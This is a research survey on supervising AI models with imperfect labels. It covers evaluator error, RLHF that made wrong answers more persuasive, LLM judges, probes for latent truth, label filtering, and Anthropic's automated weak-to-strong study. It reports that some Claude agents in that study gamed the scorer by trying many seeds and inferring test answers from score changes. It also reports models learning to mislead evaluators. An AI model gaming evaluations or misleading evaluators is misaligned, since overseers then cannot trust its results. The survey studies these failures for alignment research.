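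The specialists' accuracy rose to 80.4 percent in the first round of reviewing an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, and to 90.9 percent after two more rounds with stronger agents. In the first round, specialist and agent were both wrong on 16 claims, and the specialists corrected none of them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports less encouraging results from two studies in which people oversaw AI answers on subjects where they were unlikely to know anything the model didn't. The methods meant to help them were no better overall than simply consulting the model.

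### Answers that persuade evaluators

How hard an answer is to judge also depends on its author and the author's training. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to earn high ratings from people or from a program that imitates their ratings. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it. Each task used 250 questions.

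The table shows the evaluators' error rates in percent. The last two columns cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task | Errors before RLHF | Errors after RLHF | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model made for the task | 42.9 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Reading, with a general reward model | 40.8 | 48.2 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
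| Programming | 31.3 | 45.7 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

In the first row, evaluators' accuracy fell from slightly above chance to below it. The questions were the same and the model's own accuracy barely changed, but its wrong answers had become more convincing. If x includes the answer that the supervisor judges, this training shifts the distribution of x toward cases where g wrongly approves, so the supervisor's error rate can rise even if its rule stays the same.

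The evaluators had little time for texts that averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The training is also disputed. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model received only the beginning of each text, which in about 86 to 88 percent of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text, so it could reward arguments only for sounding right.

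When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. The measured error rates are still good evidence that hurried people approve persuasive wrong answers, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training produces many such answers.

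### Models as judges

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models judge one another's solutions to 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They measured a problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it. As problems got harder, the judges accepted a smaller share of correct solutions, but the share of wrong solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so a mistake in their own solution could lead them to reject a correct one.

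Zhou and colleagues averaged the judges' accuracy on right solutions and their accuracy on wrong ones, so that unequal numbers of each would not skew the result. Guessing gives 50 percent on this measure. On hard mathematics problems, accuracy rose with the judges' capability but leveled off at about 65 percent. On hard reasoning problems in ordinary language, the judges did worse than guessing.

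The judges also caught a smaller share of the mistakes made by stronger models. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 percent of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17 percent of those by the more capable Qwen3-32B. Even if it accepted every correct solution by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would be only 58.5 percent. This is above chance, but the judge approves about five out of six wrong solutions, so training a student on such verdicts would reward most of the student's mistakes.

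Other studies find that model judges are less accurate on hard items. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), accuracy was 94 to 98 percent on the "nearly agree" subset and 62 to 66 percent on the "ambiguous" subset, depending on how detailed the prompt was. Adding long examples to the prompt reduced errors on ambiguous items from 359 to 316 but increased errors on the other items from 47 to 159. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that general language models lose about 20 percentage points of accuracy on hard items, compared with 8 for the best systems. It also reports that single symbols or generic opening phrases led Llama-3-70B to approve wrong answers 80.6 percent of the time on average.

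*Theoria* (2026) describes a system that certifies an answer only if it can verify the reasoning step by step, and otherwise abstains. On 65 GPQA Diamond problems, it certified 34 answers, of which 33 were correct. It declined the other 31, although 26 of them were correct. It certified all seven answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry, where reasoning is harder to formalize. Abstaining kept the certified answers accurate but left most of the organic chemistry problems without a label.

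### Estimating the curve

The most direct method is to hide anchors among the problems that the supervisor labels, as Huang and colleagues did. At 400 anchors per level, a curve with ten levels of difficulty needs 4,000 anchors. A curve for people can't replace one for models, because people and models have trouble judging different items, as *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) found for summaries.

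Repeated labels are cheaper because they don't require known answers. They show whether supervisors disagree with one another, or with themselves on another day. Item response models, such as the Rasch model, go further and estimate the correct answers too. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) describes an early version called GLAD, from 2009, which treats the correct answers as unknowns alongside the labelers' abilities and the questions' difficulties. Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models*, fit the Rasch model and two extensions in a similar way:

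1. Take the majority label as the first guess at each answer.
2. Use these guesses to update the estimates of ability and difficulty.
3. Use the new estimates to recalculate the probability of each answer, which gives abler labelers more influence.
4. Repeat the last two steps.

They tested the method on six sets of crowd labels for images, music and text, and compared the results with a fit to the known answers. It recovered the labelers' abilities well on five sets, but the difficulties less precisely. That is a drawback for estimating an accuracy curve, which needs both.

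The choice of formula can also determine the curve's shape in advance. Write σ(z) for 1/(1 + e^−z), θ for ability and β for difficulty. On a yes/no question, the probability of a correct label is

- σ(θ − β) in the Rasch model, which falls toward 0 as difficulty rises;
- 1/2 + ½σ(θ − β) if we add a floor for guessing, which falls toward 1/2;
- σ(θe^γ) in GLAD, where a lower γ means a harder question, which also falls toward 1/2 if θ is positive.

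For a labeler with ability 2 and a question of difficulty 4, the Rasch model gives a 12 percent chance of labeling correctly, and the version with a floor gives 56 percent. Fitting the version with a floor means assuming in advance that labelers share no misconceptions that would push their accuracy below the floor. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes another version with a ceiling, which allows for accidental mistakes by very able answerers.

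### Errors that labelers share

Agreement between two labelers can overstate their accuracy if they share misconceptions. If their errors are independent and each is right with probability a, they agree on a fraction a² + (1 − a)² of yes/no questions, so 82 percent agreement suggests that each is right 90 percent of the time. They would also agree on about 82 percent if they shared a misconception about 20 percent of the questions and were each independently right on 87 percent of the rest, but each would then be right on only about 70 percent of all the questions.

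Item response models have the same problem. In the Rasch model, reversing every answer and the sign of every ability and difficulty leaves the probability of each label unchanged. Wullschleger and colleagues start from the majority vote to avoid the reversed solution, and say that labels would be uninformative anyway if more than half were wrong. This is reasonable for photographs of animals, but labels can be mostly correct overall and still mostly wrong on the hard questions.

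Suppose five labelers, each with ability 1, all answer "yes" to a question. If "yes" is correct and the difficulty is −2, each is right with probability σ(3), or about 0.95, so all five answer "yes" with probability 0.78. If "no" is correct and the difficulty is 4, each is wrong with probability 0.95, and all five again answer "yes" with probability 0.78. We therefore can't tell from the labels whether the question is very easy or so hard that all five labelers got it wrong.

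The method of Wullschleger and colleagues uses disagreement among the labelers as its first estimate of difficulty, so it would initially classify this question as easy, along with the hundred hard questions about infinite series. Because the labels on those hundred questions all agree, the method would estimate their accuracy at close to 100 percent, when it is actually 40 percent.

AI judges share many errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 92 cases from a medical benchmark that another judge had gotten wrong. They repeated its mistake in 55.8 percent of their verdicts, compared with 27.5 percent if the errors had been independent. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that wrongly assuming independence can make an assessment of an AI system's safety overconfident. When four studies each have a 10 percent chance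 of being wrong, the chance that all four are wrong is 0.01 percent if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if they all depend on the same doubtful assumption.

### Few known answers to the hardest problems

Only anchors, which are questions with known answers, can reveal an error that labelers share, and they become scarcer as problems get harder. Hase and colleagues used 1,143 science and mathematics questions at high-school level and 603 at college level. Hard anchors are also a biased sample, because researchers often keep the questions that experts agree on. GPQA Diamond, for example, leaves out every question that either expert validator got wrong, including any where a misconception led the validator to reject the official answer.

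A developer could measure accuracy on easier problems and extrapolate, but the result depends on the formula. In the 300-question example, the supervisor is right on 98 percent of the easy questions and 80 percent of the medium ones. If difficulty rises as much from medium to hard as from easy to medium, the Rasch model predicts 25 percent accuracy on the hard questions. Adding a floor for guessing raises the prediction to 54 percent, though both formulas fit the two measured points exactly.

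Researchers can get more anchors by planting errors. Huang and colleagues point out that confirming that a deliberate change made a claim wrong is easier than checking an unknown claim. But the method tests only for mistakes that the researchers can think of and recognize. For most hard questions outside formal mathematics, the developer has to wait for a later experiment or rely on better-informed people.

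## Whether easy labels teach the truth or the supervisor's judgment

Correct labels on easy questions fit both the true rule f and the supervisor's rule g. The human simulator argument doesn't establish which one a student will learn, because that depends on the student's inductive biases. Researchers can study these biases by training a student on questions where two rules agree and testing it on questions where they differ.

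### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer yes/no questions correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to follow a false rule when it contained "Bob". Under one of Bob's rules, the largest city in a state or province is its capital, so Chicago is the capital of Illinois. Another rule raises the first digit of every sum by one, so 37 + 15 equals 62. They fine-tuned eight models of up to 12 billion parameters on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 fine-tuned models.

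A model that gives Bob's answer may still represent the correct one internally. Mallen and colleagues looked for it with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and score each statement as true or false. They trained the probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. A probe fits the labels on Alice's prompts equally well whether it tracks the truth or what the model is about to output, but the two can differ on Bob's prompts.

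The researchers measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The best probes recovered 89 percent of the gap between probes trained on Bob's answers and probes trained on correct answers. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best probes reached 0.79, recovering about 75 percent of the gap between probes trained on Bob's answers (0.53) and probes trained on correct answers (0.87).

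Probes on the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, while probes on later layers sometimes tracked the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer on the kind of question it was trained on. A developer could choose this layer using only easy labels.

They also tried two unsupervised probes, which look for a direction in the activations that separates statements from their negations. Both recovered 54 percent of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions, but only 15 and 36 percent after training on all the questions, including Bob's hard ones. This may be because Bob's rule also gives opposite answers to a statement and its negation, so consistency alone can't exclude it.

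### How Bob differs from a human supervisor

Bob resembles the supervisor with the false belief about infinite series in that the errors follow a fixed rule and the model's answers are less accurate than its knowledge.

However, the models learned the correct answers to hard questions from the experiment's own fine-tuning, which used correct labels at every difficulty on Alice's prompts. A developer who lacks correct labels for hard questions can't train a model this way. The fine-tuning may also have made the truth easier for a probe to find.

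Bob's rule also gives wrong answers to many easy questions, and the name in the prompt signals when it applies. The supervisor's belief about series gives the right answer to every easy question, and nothing marks the hard questions on which it fails. Mallen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study a model that always uses a mechanism that differs from the truth only on questions nobody can check. They also built a detector that distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95, using only Alice's easy questions as a reference. Such a detector would have no switch between rules to find in a model that imitated its supervisor on all questions.

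Finally, Bob's rules were new to the models, whereas models learn about human judgments during pretraining. This could make it harder for a probe to distinguish whether a proof is correct from whether people would say it is.

### Three challenges

Researchers from the MATS and Anthropic fellowship programs and Anthropic tested a wider range of methods in conditions closer to real supervision. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, assumed that the developer has labels for an easy dataset but none for the hard task. They used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters that had no training beyond pretraining, and compared three approaches:

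- **Easy labels:** a probe trains on correctly labeled statements about which of two numbers is larger.
- **No labels:** a probe looks for a consistent direction in the activations, or the model labels some examples, sees its own labels in the next prompt and labels again.
- **Combinations:** a probe trains on both objectives at once, or many probes vote, with weights based on their agreement with each other or their accuracy on the easy dataset.

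The first challenge was a prominent feature other than truth. For each math word problem, the methods had to pick the correct solution out of two. Canavan and colleagues added a sentence in which a professor endorsed one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points when the feature was unusual punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense.

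Burns and colleagues also found that student models copy an opinion in the prompt, but in their test the opinion matched the training labels. Here the professor was right only half the time, and training did not reward agreement. The models' tendency to follow the professor must therefore have come from pretraining, as would a tendency to imitate human judgment.

Clear instructions didn't solve the problem. When the prompt asked whether a politician's statement was factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statement's political leaning better than its accuracy. Only votes among probes based on the main directions of variation in the activations avoided this. But when the prompt asked which comments in a set of online comments were sexually explicit, even these votes matched toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

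The second challenge was unbalanced data. A developer looking for rare failures has mostly examples without failures, and doesn't know exactly how many contain one. On the math problems, unsupervised probes did much worse than with balanced data when every solution in the training set was correct. To the researchers' surprise, the probes did as well or better when every solution was wrong.

Canavan and colleagues also used a computer security dataset, in which the methods had to tell harmless activity from harmful. When at least 99 percent of the training examples were harmless, only the probe trained on number comparisons exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the larger model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one. This is the study's strongest evidence for easy labels, since comparing numbers has little to do with computer security. The imbalance could not affect this probe, which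 never trained on the security data. The unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data, partly because of features such as answer length, according to the researchers' shorter account, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026).

For the third challenge, the researchers mixed math solutions with political opinions that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method gives correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and opinions scores in between. With G for the math scores, P for the political ones and μ for their averages, Canavan and colleagues defined

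relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / (½ Var(G) + ½ Var(P) + ¼ (μ_G − μ_P)²).

This figure is 50 percent if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. If the averages are equal but the math scores have a variance of 4 and the political scores a variance of 1, it is 80 percent. No method that lacked correct labels for the task reached 60 percent, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the math problems. The method that repeatedly reused its own labels eventually marked all politically liberal answers as correct. A developer could not use such scores to find where training on easy questions stops working.

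No method was reliable on all three challenges, and the combinations helped only sometimes. But the easy dataset was very different from the tasks, so a probe trained on simple math problems might have done better. Canavan and colleagues also didn't test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and the models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning. On the other hand, the researchers made the tests easier for the methods by using correct answers to choose the layer and to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". A developer without those answers would have to guess, and might not notice a failure.

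### What is true and what sounds true

Later in 2026, Wen, Wu and colleagues tested this more directly in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*. They gave models 8 or 100 labeled claims that were obviously true or false, such as "the Renaissance began in Japan". Labeling these claims by whether they were true or by whether they sounded true would give the same labels. The two rules gave different answers on the test claims. For example, a day on Mercury is longer than a year there, although this sounds false, and frogs are not reptiles, although many people think they are.

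The researchers ran the test on versions of the open models OLMo 3 and Apertus saved at different stages of pretraining. The models switched back and forth between answering by truth and answering by plausibility, even though their scores on ordinary benchmarks were stable. In a similar arithmetic test, the answers to the examples in the prompt ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, so a model could either continue the sequence or do the next calculation. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model got 81 percent right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none right after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent right after 2.21 trillion.

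The rule that a student learns from easy examples can therefore depend on the week in which its developer stopped pretraining. Wen and colleagues suggest that general and shallow mechanisms compete for capacity in the network, and that recent training data determines which one prevails. In a small experiment on the arithmetic task, they steered the model toward either rule by selecting the data. Larger models followed the intended rule more often, but a version that did so on one dataset often failed on another. Measures of how simple a model's internal solution was did not reliably predict which rule it followed, so the study gives little support to the hope that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth.

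Easy labels can also fail to identify the truth when there is no human judgment for a probe to learn instead. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), Poulis, Crovella and Terzi trained probes on facts and sums of increasing difficulty. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a given country had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. The model's activations therefore contained information about the harder statements that the first probe had not learned to use. The harder statements were also longer, which may explain part of the drop, and the models had at most 9 billion parameters.

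Poulis and colleagues also found a false rule that fits easy labels perfectly. In some early layers, a probe trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" classified almost all of them correctly but misclassified nearly every negated statement. A probe would do this if it tracked whether the city and country belong together rather than whether the statement is true. Probes trained the same way in the middle layers handled negation well.

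A developer can keep a model from learning some false rules by adding easy examples on which those rules fail. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) proposes a probe trained on elementary facts, including answers that conflict with the model's instructions, so that the probe can't succeed by tracking what the model was told to say. This doesn't work against a supervisor's rule that is correct on every easy question, because no easy example exists on which that rule fails.

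*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) cautions that even a probe that passes such tests may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true. More encouragingly, in the same paper, a probe for what people believed in a past era pointed in a direction nearly unrelated to that of the probe for truth. Models can apparently represent some human beliefs separately from the truth, but a probe trained on easy labels still has to find the direction for truth.

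### A chain of assumptions

Supporters of this research hope to combine easy labels with a method such as internal coherence maximization (ICM), since they don't necessarily expect easy labels to be enough. ICM, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another, without asking people to provide them. Supporters hope ICM can make a model good at hard tasks without teaching it to exploit people's mistakes, but this requires roughly eight assumptions.

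| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1. Good behavior is the most natural thing to learn from good labels on easy tasks. | Mixed. The probes of Mallen and colleagues mostly found the truth, but those of Canavan and colleagues often found a more prominent feature. |
| 2. Easy labels alone don't carry good behavior over to hard tasks. | Disputed for accuracy. Kordi and colleagues found that the benefit fades with distance, while Hase and colleagues recovered most of it. |
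| 3. Reliable labels on hard tasks cost too much. | True for many subjects, but not for formal proofs. |
| 4. Unreliable labels on hard tasks are affordable. | Plausible, since non-experts and weaker models can provide them. |
| 5. Unreliable labels teach most of the ability that reliable ones would. | Often true of language questions in OpenAI's 2023 experiments, but not of reward modeling. |
| 6. A student trained to maximize unreliable labels most naturally learns to exploit their errors. | Some support from the experiments on persuasive wrong answers, although critics dispute how the models were trained. |
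| 7. ICM teaches most of the ability that reliable labels would. | Promising. A reward model that Anthropic trained with ICM beat one trained on human labels on a standard benchmark. |
| 8. ICM leads the student to the most natural rule. | Doubtful. A cheaper method with similar accuracy settled on political leaning in the tests of Canavan and colleagues. |

The first two assumptions are compatible, because a student can learn the right aim from easy tasks and still lack the skill for hard ones. The first and last assumptions are the weakest, and the argument needs both. A method that always finds the most natural rule will always fail if that rule is not the intended one. On the questions about infinite series, labels based on whether the terms shrink toward zero are as consistent as the correct answers and at least as predictable, so coherence does not favor the correct answers.

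## Training only on labels judged reliable

A developer who can't get reliable labels for hard problems can often get unreliable ones, some of which will be correct. If the developer can estimate which ones are correct, they can train the student on those alone. The remaining labels mostly follow the true rule f, so little of the concept shift is left. But supervisors are right more often on easy problems, so the remaining problems are easier than the ones the student will face in use. Filtering therefore replaces much of the concept shift with covariate shift.

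### Filtering the three hundred questions

In the earlier example, the supervisor labels 98 of 100 easy questions correctly, 80 of 100 medium ones and 40 of 100 hard ones.

| Labels kept | Number | Correct | Share that are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 300 | 72.7 percent | 33 percent |
| Easy and medium | 200 | 89 percent | 0 |
| Easy only | 100 | 98 percent | 0 |
| Every correct label and no others | 218 | 100 percent | 18 percent |

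A looser filter can work better than the strictest one. When errors are random, n labels with error rate η are worth roughly n(1 − 2η)² correct ones. If all the supervisor's errors were random, the 300 labels would be worth about 62 correct ones, the 200 easy and medium labels about 122, and the 100 easy labels about 92. Dropping the medium questions removes 20 errors but also 80 correct labels.

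Even a filter that kept exactly the 218 correct labels would not correct the misconception about infinite series. The supervisor answered "yes" to all 100 hard questions, so the 40 hard labels that remain are all "yes" and are consistent with both the false belief and the truth. The filter removes the 60 series that could refute the belief, because the supervisor got them all wrong. A student could fit all the remaining hard labels and still get 60 percent of new hard questions wrong.

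The perfect filter favors series with a finite sum because its choice depends on the label. A filter that depended only on difficulty would keep all the hard questions or none of them. To see the difference in general, let s(x, y) be the probability that the filter keeps label y on problem x. Among the kept labels,

P(y | x, kept) = P(y | x) s(x, y) / Σ P(y′ | x) s(x, y′),

where the sum runs over all possible labels y′. If s depends only on the problem, it cancels, and filtering changes only the mix of problems. If s also depends on the label, filtering changes how often each problem gets each label. This is how a good filter removes errors. On a medium question, where 80 percent of labels are correct, a filter that keeps 90 percent of correct labels and 30 percent of wrong ones raises the share of correct labels to 92 percent.

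A bad filter can do the reverse. Suppose it keeps every "yes" but only a fifth of the "no" labels, perhaps because it was trained on data in which "no" was usually wrong. On a medium question whose correct answer is "no", the supervisor says "no" 80 percent of the time. After filtering, 56 percent of the labels for that question are a wrong "yes" (0.2/(0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2)). The filter has turned random errors, which more labels would average out, into a systematic error.

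Filters also tend to discard correct labels on hard problems. A common method keeps the examples that a model fits most closely, because wrong labels are usually harder to fit. But correct labels on difficult examples are hard to fit too. In a test on a food-recognition dataset in *Learning What to Trust in Multimodal Learning under Noisy Supervision* (2026), about 11 percent of the correctly labeled examples were harder to fit than the median example. The paper's own method, designed to keep such examples, kept only 56 percent of them. *Improving Large-Scale Weakly Supervised ASR by Filtering and Selection* (2026) describes the same risk in speech recognition, where a filter that drops transcripts unlike the model's own can leave mostly recordings that are easy to recognize.

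### Trust functions

The most thorough test of filtering is in *Trust Functions*, in which researchers at Johns Hopkins University trained a small neural network to predict whether a weak model's label is correct. The network reads the weak model's activations at the last word or symbol of its answer and outputs a score between 0 and 1. The method has four steps:

1. Have the weak model answer problems with known answers, and train the network to predict which of its answers are right.
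2. Have the weak model label the target problems, whose correct answers the developer doesn't have.
3. Score these labels with the network and keep those with the highest scores.
4. Train the student on the labels that remain.

On chess puzzles, a network that read the weak model's activations just before it answered, when only the problem was available, had an AUROC of 0.74 at telling correct labels from wrong ones. A network that read the activations at the end of the answer, when the answer was available too, reached 0.96. The second network needed a lot of data to do this, since its AUROC was only 0.76 with 100 labeled puzzles and 0.84 with 1,000.

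Like Hase and colleagues, the researchers measured how much of the benefit of training on correct labels the student recovered, with the untrained student as the baseline. They compared filtered labels with the same number of unfiltered ones. The ranges in the table cover different supervisors and students. A figure above 100 percent means the student did better than one trained on the same number of correct labels.

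| Task | Source of the predictor's training data | Kept labels that were correct | Benefit recovered, unfiltered labels | Benefit recovered, filtered labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | A different multiple-choice exam (MMLU) | 93–98 percent | 12–91 percent | 93–114 percent |
| Mathematics | Easier competition problems (MATH) | 68–73 percent | 73–85 percent | 89–93 percent |
| Chess puzzles | The same collection of puzzles | 93–95 percent | 70–96 percent | 76–111 percent |

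The largest improvement was for a 13-billion-parameter student on general knowledge. It scored 73.8 percent before training, 74.7 percent after training on unfiltered labels, 80.9 percent with filtered labels and 81.2 percent with correct ones.

The mathematics results are harder to interpret. The weakest supervisor solved only about 4 percent of the test problems, yet even its unfiltered labels gave students most of the benefit of correct ones. The students were Qwen models, which earlier research had found can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correctness. The researchers therefore repeated the test with a Llama student and a predictor trained on grade-school problems. On competition problems, training on unfiltered labels lowered the student's accuracy from 45.8 to 43.0 percent, while training on filtered labels raised it to 51.1 percent,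 close to the 51.7 percent it reached with correct labels. This is better evidence that filtering helps and that a filter can work on problems somewhat harder than those it was trained on, although the filter kept only 500 of about 7,500 labels.

In chess, the benefit came mainly from which puzzles the filter kept. When the researchers replaced the kept labels with the official answers, which changed about 5 percent of them, the 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy went from 44.1 to 43.6 percent. A same-sized student trained on other puzzles with official answers reached 39.9 percent. The kept puzzles were easier than average, but this doesn't explain the difference, because a random sample of equally easy puzzles with unfiltered labels helped smaller students but not the two largest.

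The predictor failed when the task format changed. A predictor trained on the MMLU exam had an average AUROC of 0.92 on five other multiple-choice datasets, while one trained on chess puzzles had an AUROC of 0.56 on the same datasets, little better than guessing. At least in general knowledge and mathematics, the researchers also used correct answers from the target tasks to decide how many labels to keep. A developer without those answers couldn't do this.

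### Confidence and agreement

A trust function requires access to the supervisor's activations, so it works when the supervisor is a weak model but not when it is a person. Other filters use only the labels and how confident or consistent the supervisor is.

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small language models on human judgments of which of two chatbot responses is better, then had them label more pairs. Students that trained on only the most confident 30 percent of these labels did better than students trained on human labels for all the pairs. Afzali and colleagues then kept every label but gave each one the weight

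2 × (1 / (1 + e^−d) − 1/2),

where d is the difference between the small model's scores for the two responses. A pair with equal scores gets no weight, and a pair with d = 2 gets a weight of 0.76. But the comparison used a separate reward model as the judge, not people, and the researchers ran each experiment only once.

Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, had the weak model solve each mathematics problem ten times and kept the problem only if enough of the solutions reached the same answer. Raising the threshold for required agreement made the remaining labels more accurate, but the average difficulty fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of counting and probability problems fell from 10.8 to 4.3 percent. As the threshold rose, the student improved at first and then got worse.

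To recover the discarded problems, Shi and colleagues had the trained student answer them, kept its consistent answers, and trained the original strong model again on these answers and the labels that had passed the first filter. With Llama 3 models, accuracy on grade-school problems was 75.2 percent with unfiltered labels, 80.3 percent after the first filter and 81.5 percent after the second round. On competition problems it was 18.2, 34.0 and 35.2 percent. Filtering the student's answers was necessary, because adding all of them did not improve accuracy and usually lowered it.

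A developer with several supervisors can keep only the labels they agree on. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) did this for individual steps in reasoning about how switching off one gene affects another, and also checked whether the supervisors agreed on similar steps. Training only on steps that passed both tests, about 62 percent of the labels, gave nearly the same result as training on all of them. Steps on which the supervisors disagreed, but for which they agreed on similar steps, were poor training data alone but helped when added to the reliable ones. Some of these were probably correct labels on hard steps. However, the automated supervisors were given the correct final answer to each question, which a developer wouldn't have for an unsolved problem.

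Filtering labels by confidence, consistency or agreement fails when supervisors share a misconception. Suppose we collect five labels for each of the 300 questions and keep a question only if all five agree. We would keep about 90 easy questions and 33 medium ones, nearly all with correct labels. But we would also keep all 100 hard questions, 60 of them with wrong labels. About 73 percent of the kept labels would be correct, roughly the same as with no filter, and the share of hard questions would rise from 33 to 45 percent. If we instead took the majority answer on all 300 questions, about 78 percent of the labels would be correct.

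### Few good labels or many poor ones

A developer can also spend the labeling budget on fewer but better labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, priced each correct label at $1 and each weak model's label at 10 cents, then tried different ways to divide a fixed budget. The student trained first on the weak labels and then on the correct ones. Buying only weak labels worked best with a budget of $64 or less, a mixture worked best between about $256 and $512, and buying only correct labels worked best from about $1,024.

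Larger students needed fewer correct labels. On exam questions, 256 to 1,024 correct labels were enough to elicit most of what a 70-billion-parameter model knew, but they were not reliably enough for an 8-billion-parameter model. This supports training very able students on small sets of good labels. But Mallen and Belrose could buy a correct label for any problem at the same price, whereas a filter yields few correct labels on hard problems, however many labels the developer collects.

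### Estimating the errors instead

Instead of discarding doubtful labels, a developer can estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on each kind of problem and adjust for it. By Bayes' rule,

odds of "yes" given the label = prior odds of "yes" × (chance of this label if "yes" is correct / chance of this label if "no" is correct).

The prior can come from the student's own opinion. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the supervisor labels the problem "yes". If supervisors are right 90 percent of the time on such problems, the odds become (0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.1) ≈ 3.9, or a probability of 79 percent, so the answer changes to "yes". If they are right only 55 percent of the time, the probability is 34 percent, so the answer stays "no". For the infinite series, the supervisor says "yes" whether or not the sum is finite, so the second ratio is 1 and the label has no effect.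 Unlike a filter, this method can keep all 100 hard questions without teaching the student the misconception, but only if the student already knows enough to supply better answers.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, report a version of this method that needs no correct labels. An AI agent devised it during a study in which Anthropic used its own model to search for better ways to train on weak labels. The method, called EM Posterior, works as follows:

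1. Ask the untrained student each question with several prompts, and with the two responses in both orders, to get its average opinion and how stable that opinion is.
2. Assume that the supervisor's error rates depend on its confidence, the student's opinion, the stability of that opinion and whether the two agree. Find the dependence that makes the observed labels most probable.
3. Combine the student's opinion with the supervisor's label by Bayes' rule, and train the student on the resulting probabilities.
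4. Use the trained student's answers to re-estimate the error rates and the labels, then train again.

The accuracy of the error rates in the second step depends on the accuracy of the student's predictions. If the student makes the same systematic errors as the supervisor, the method will classify the supervisor as reliable.

### Anthropic's automated study

In the study, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to raise the performance gap recovered (PGR). The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the task was to judge which of two chatbot responses people prefer. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, including training on the most confident labels, and reached a PGR of 0.23. The Claude copies reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000.

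The agents found filters that did much better than the simple confidence filter the human researchers had tried. One method reached 0.93 by giving more weight to labels that agreed with a direction in the student's activations that seemed to represent truth. EM Posterior reached 0.78. Another method reached 0.75 by keeping the half of the labels that best fitted the structure of the student's activations. A fourth reached 0.68 by training first on the more confident half of the labels and then on all of them.

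The 0.97 figure is probably too optimistic, because the agents could submit answers for scoring without limit. Some tried many random seeds and kept the best, and some worked out individual test answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the researchers disqualified the entries in which they detected such cheating. But a method chosen for its test score usually does worse on new data.

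The researchers then applied the two best methods to new tasks, allowing changes to settings but not to the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best scored 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in programming. Wen and colleagues explain that it relied heavily on the student's predictions before training, which were much weaker for code.

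Wen and colleagues tested EM Posterior, one of the agents' methods, at production scale on Claude Sonnet 4 with a dataset of helpfulness judgments. It improved the score by half a point, which could be due to chance. They think the model's own predictions of which response was better were too weak to correct the labels. Under Bayes' rule, a student that gives both responses equal odds of being better can only follow the supervisor's label. The researchers had asked the model to choose immediately, and suspect that letting it reason first would have made its predictions stronger. Anthropic describes the method it tried as the agents' most effective, but EM Posterior was not the one with a PGR of 0.97, so the best method may never have been tested at production scale.

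### Whether the filter works on hard problems

Developers filter labels to avoid relying on a student to generalize from easy problems to hard ones. But a filter that learned from easy problems must itself generalize to hard ones, and if it doesn't, the developer has only moved the generalization failure from the student to the filter.

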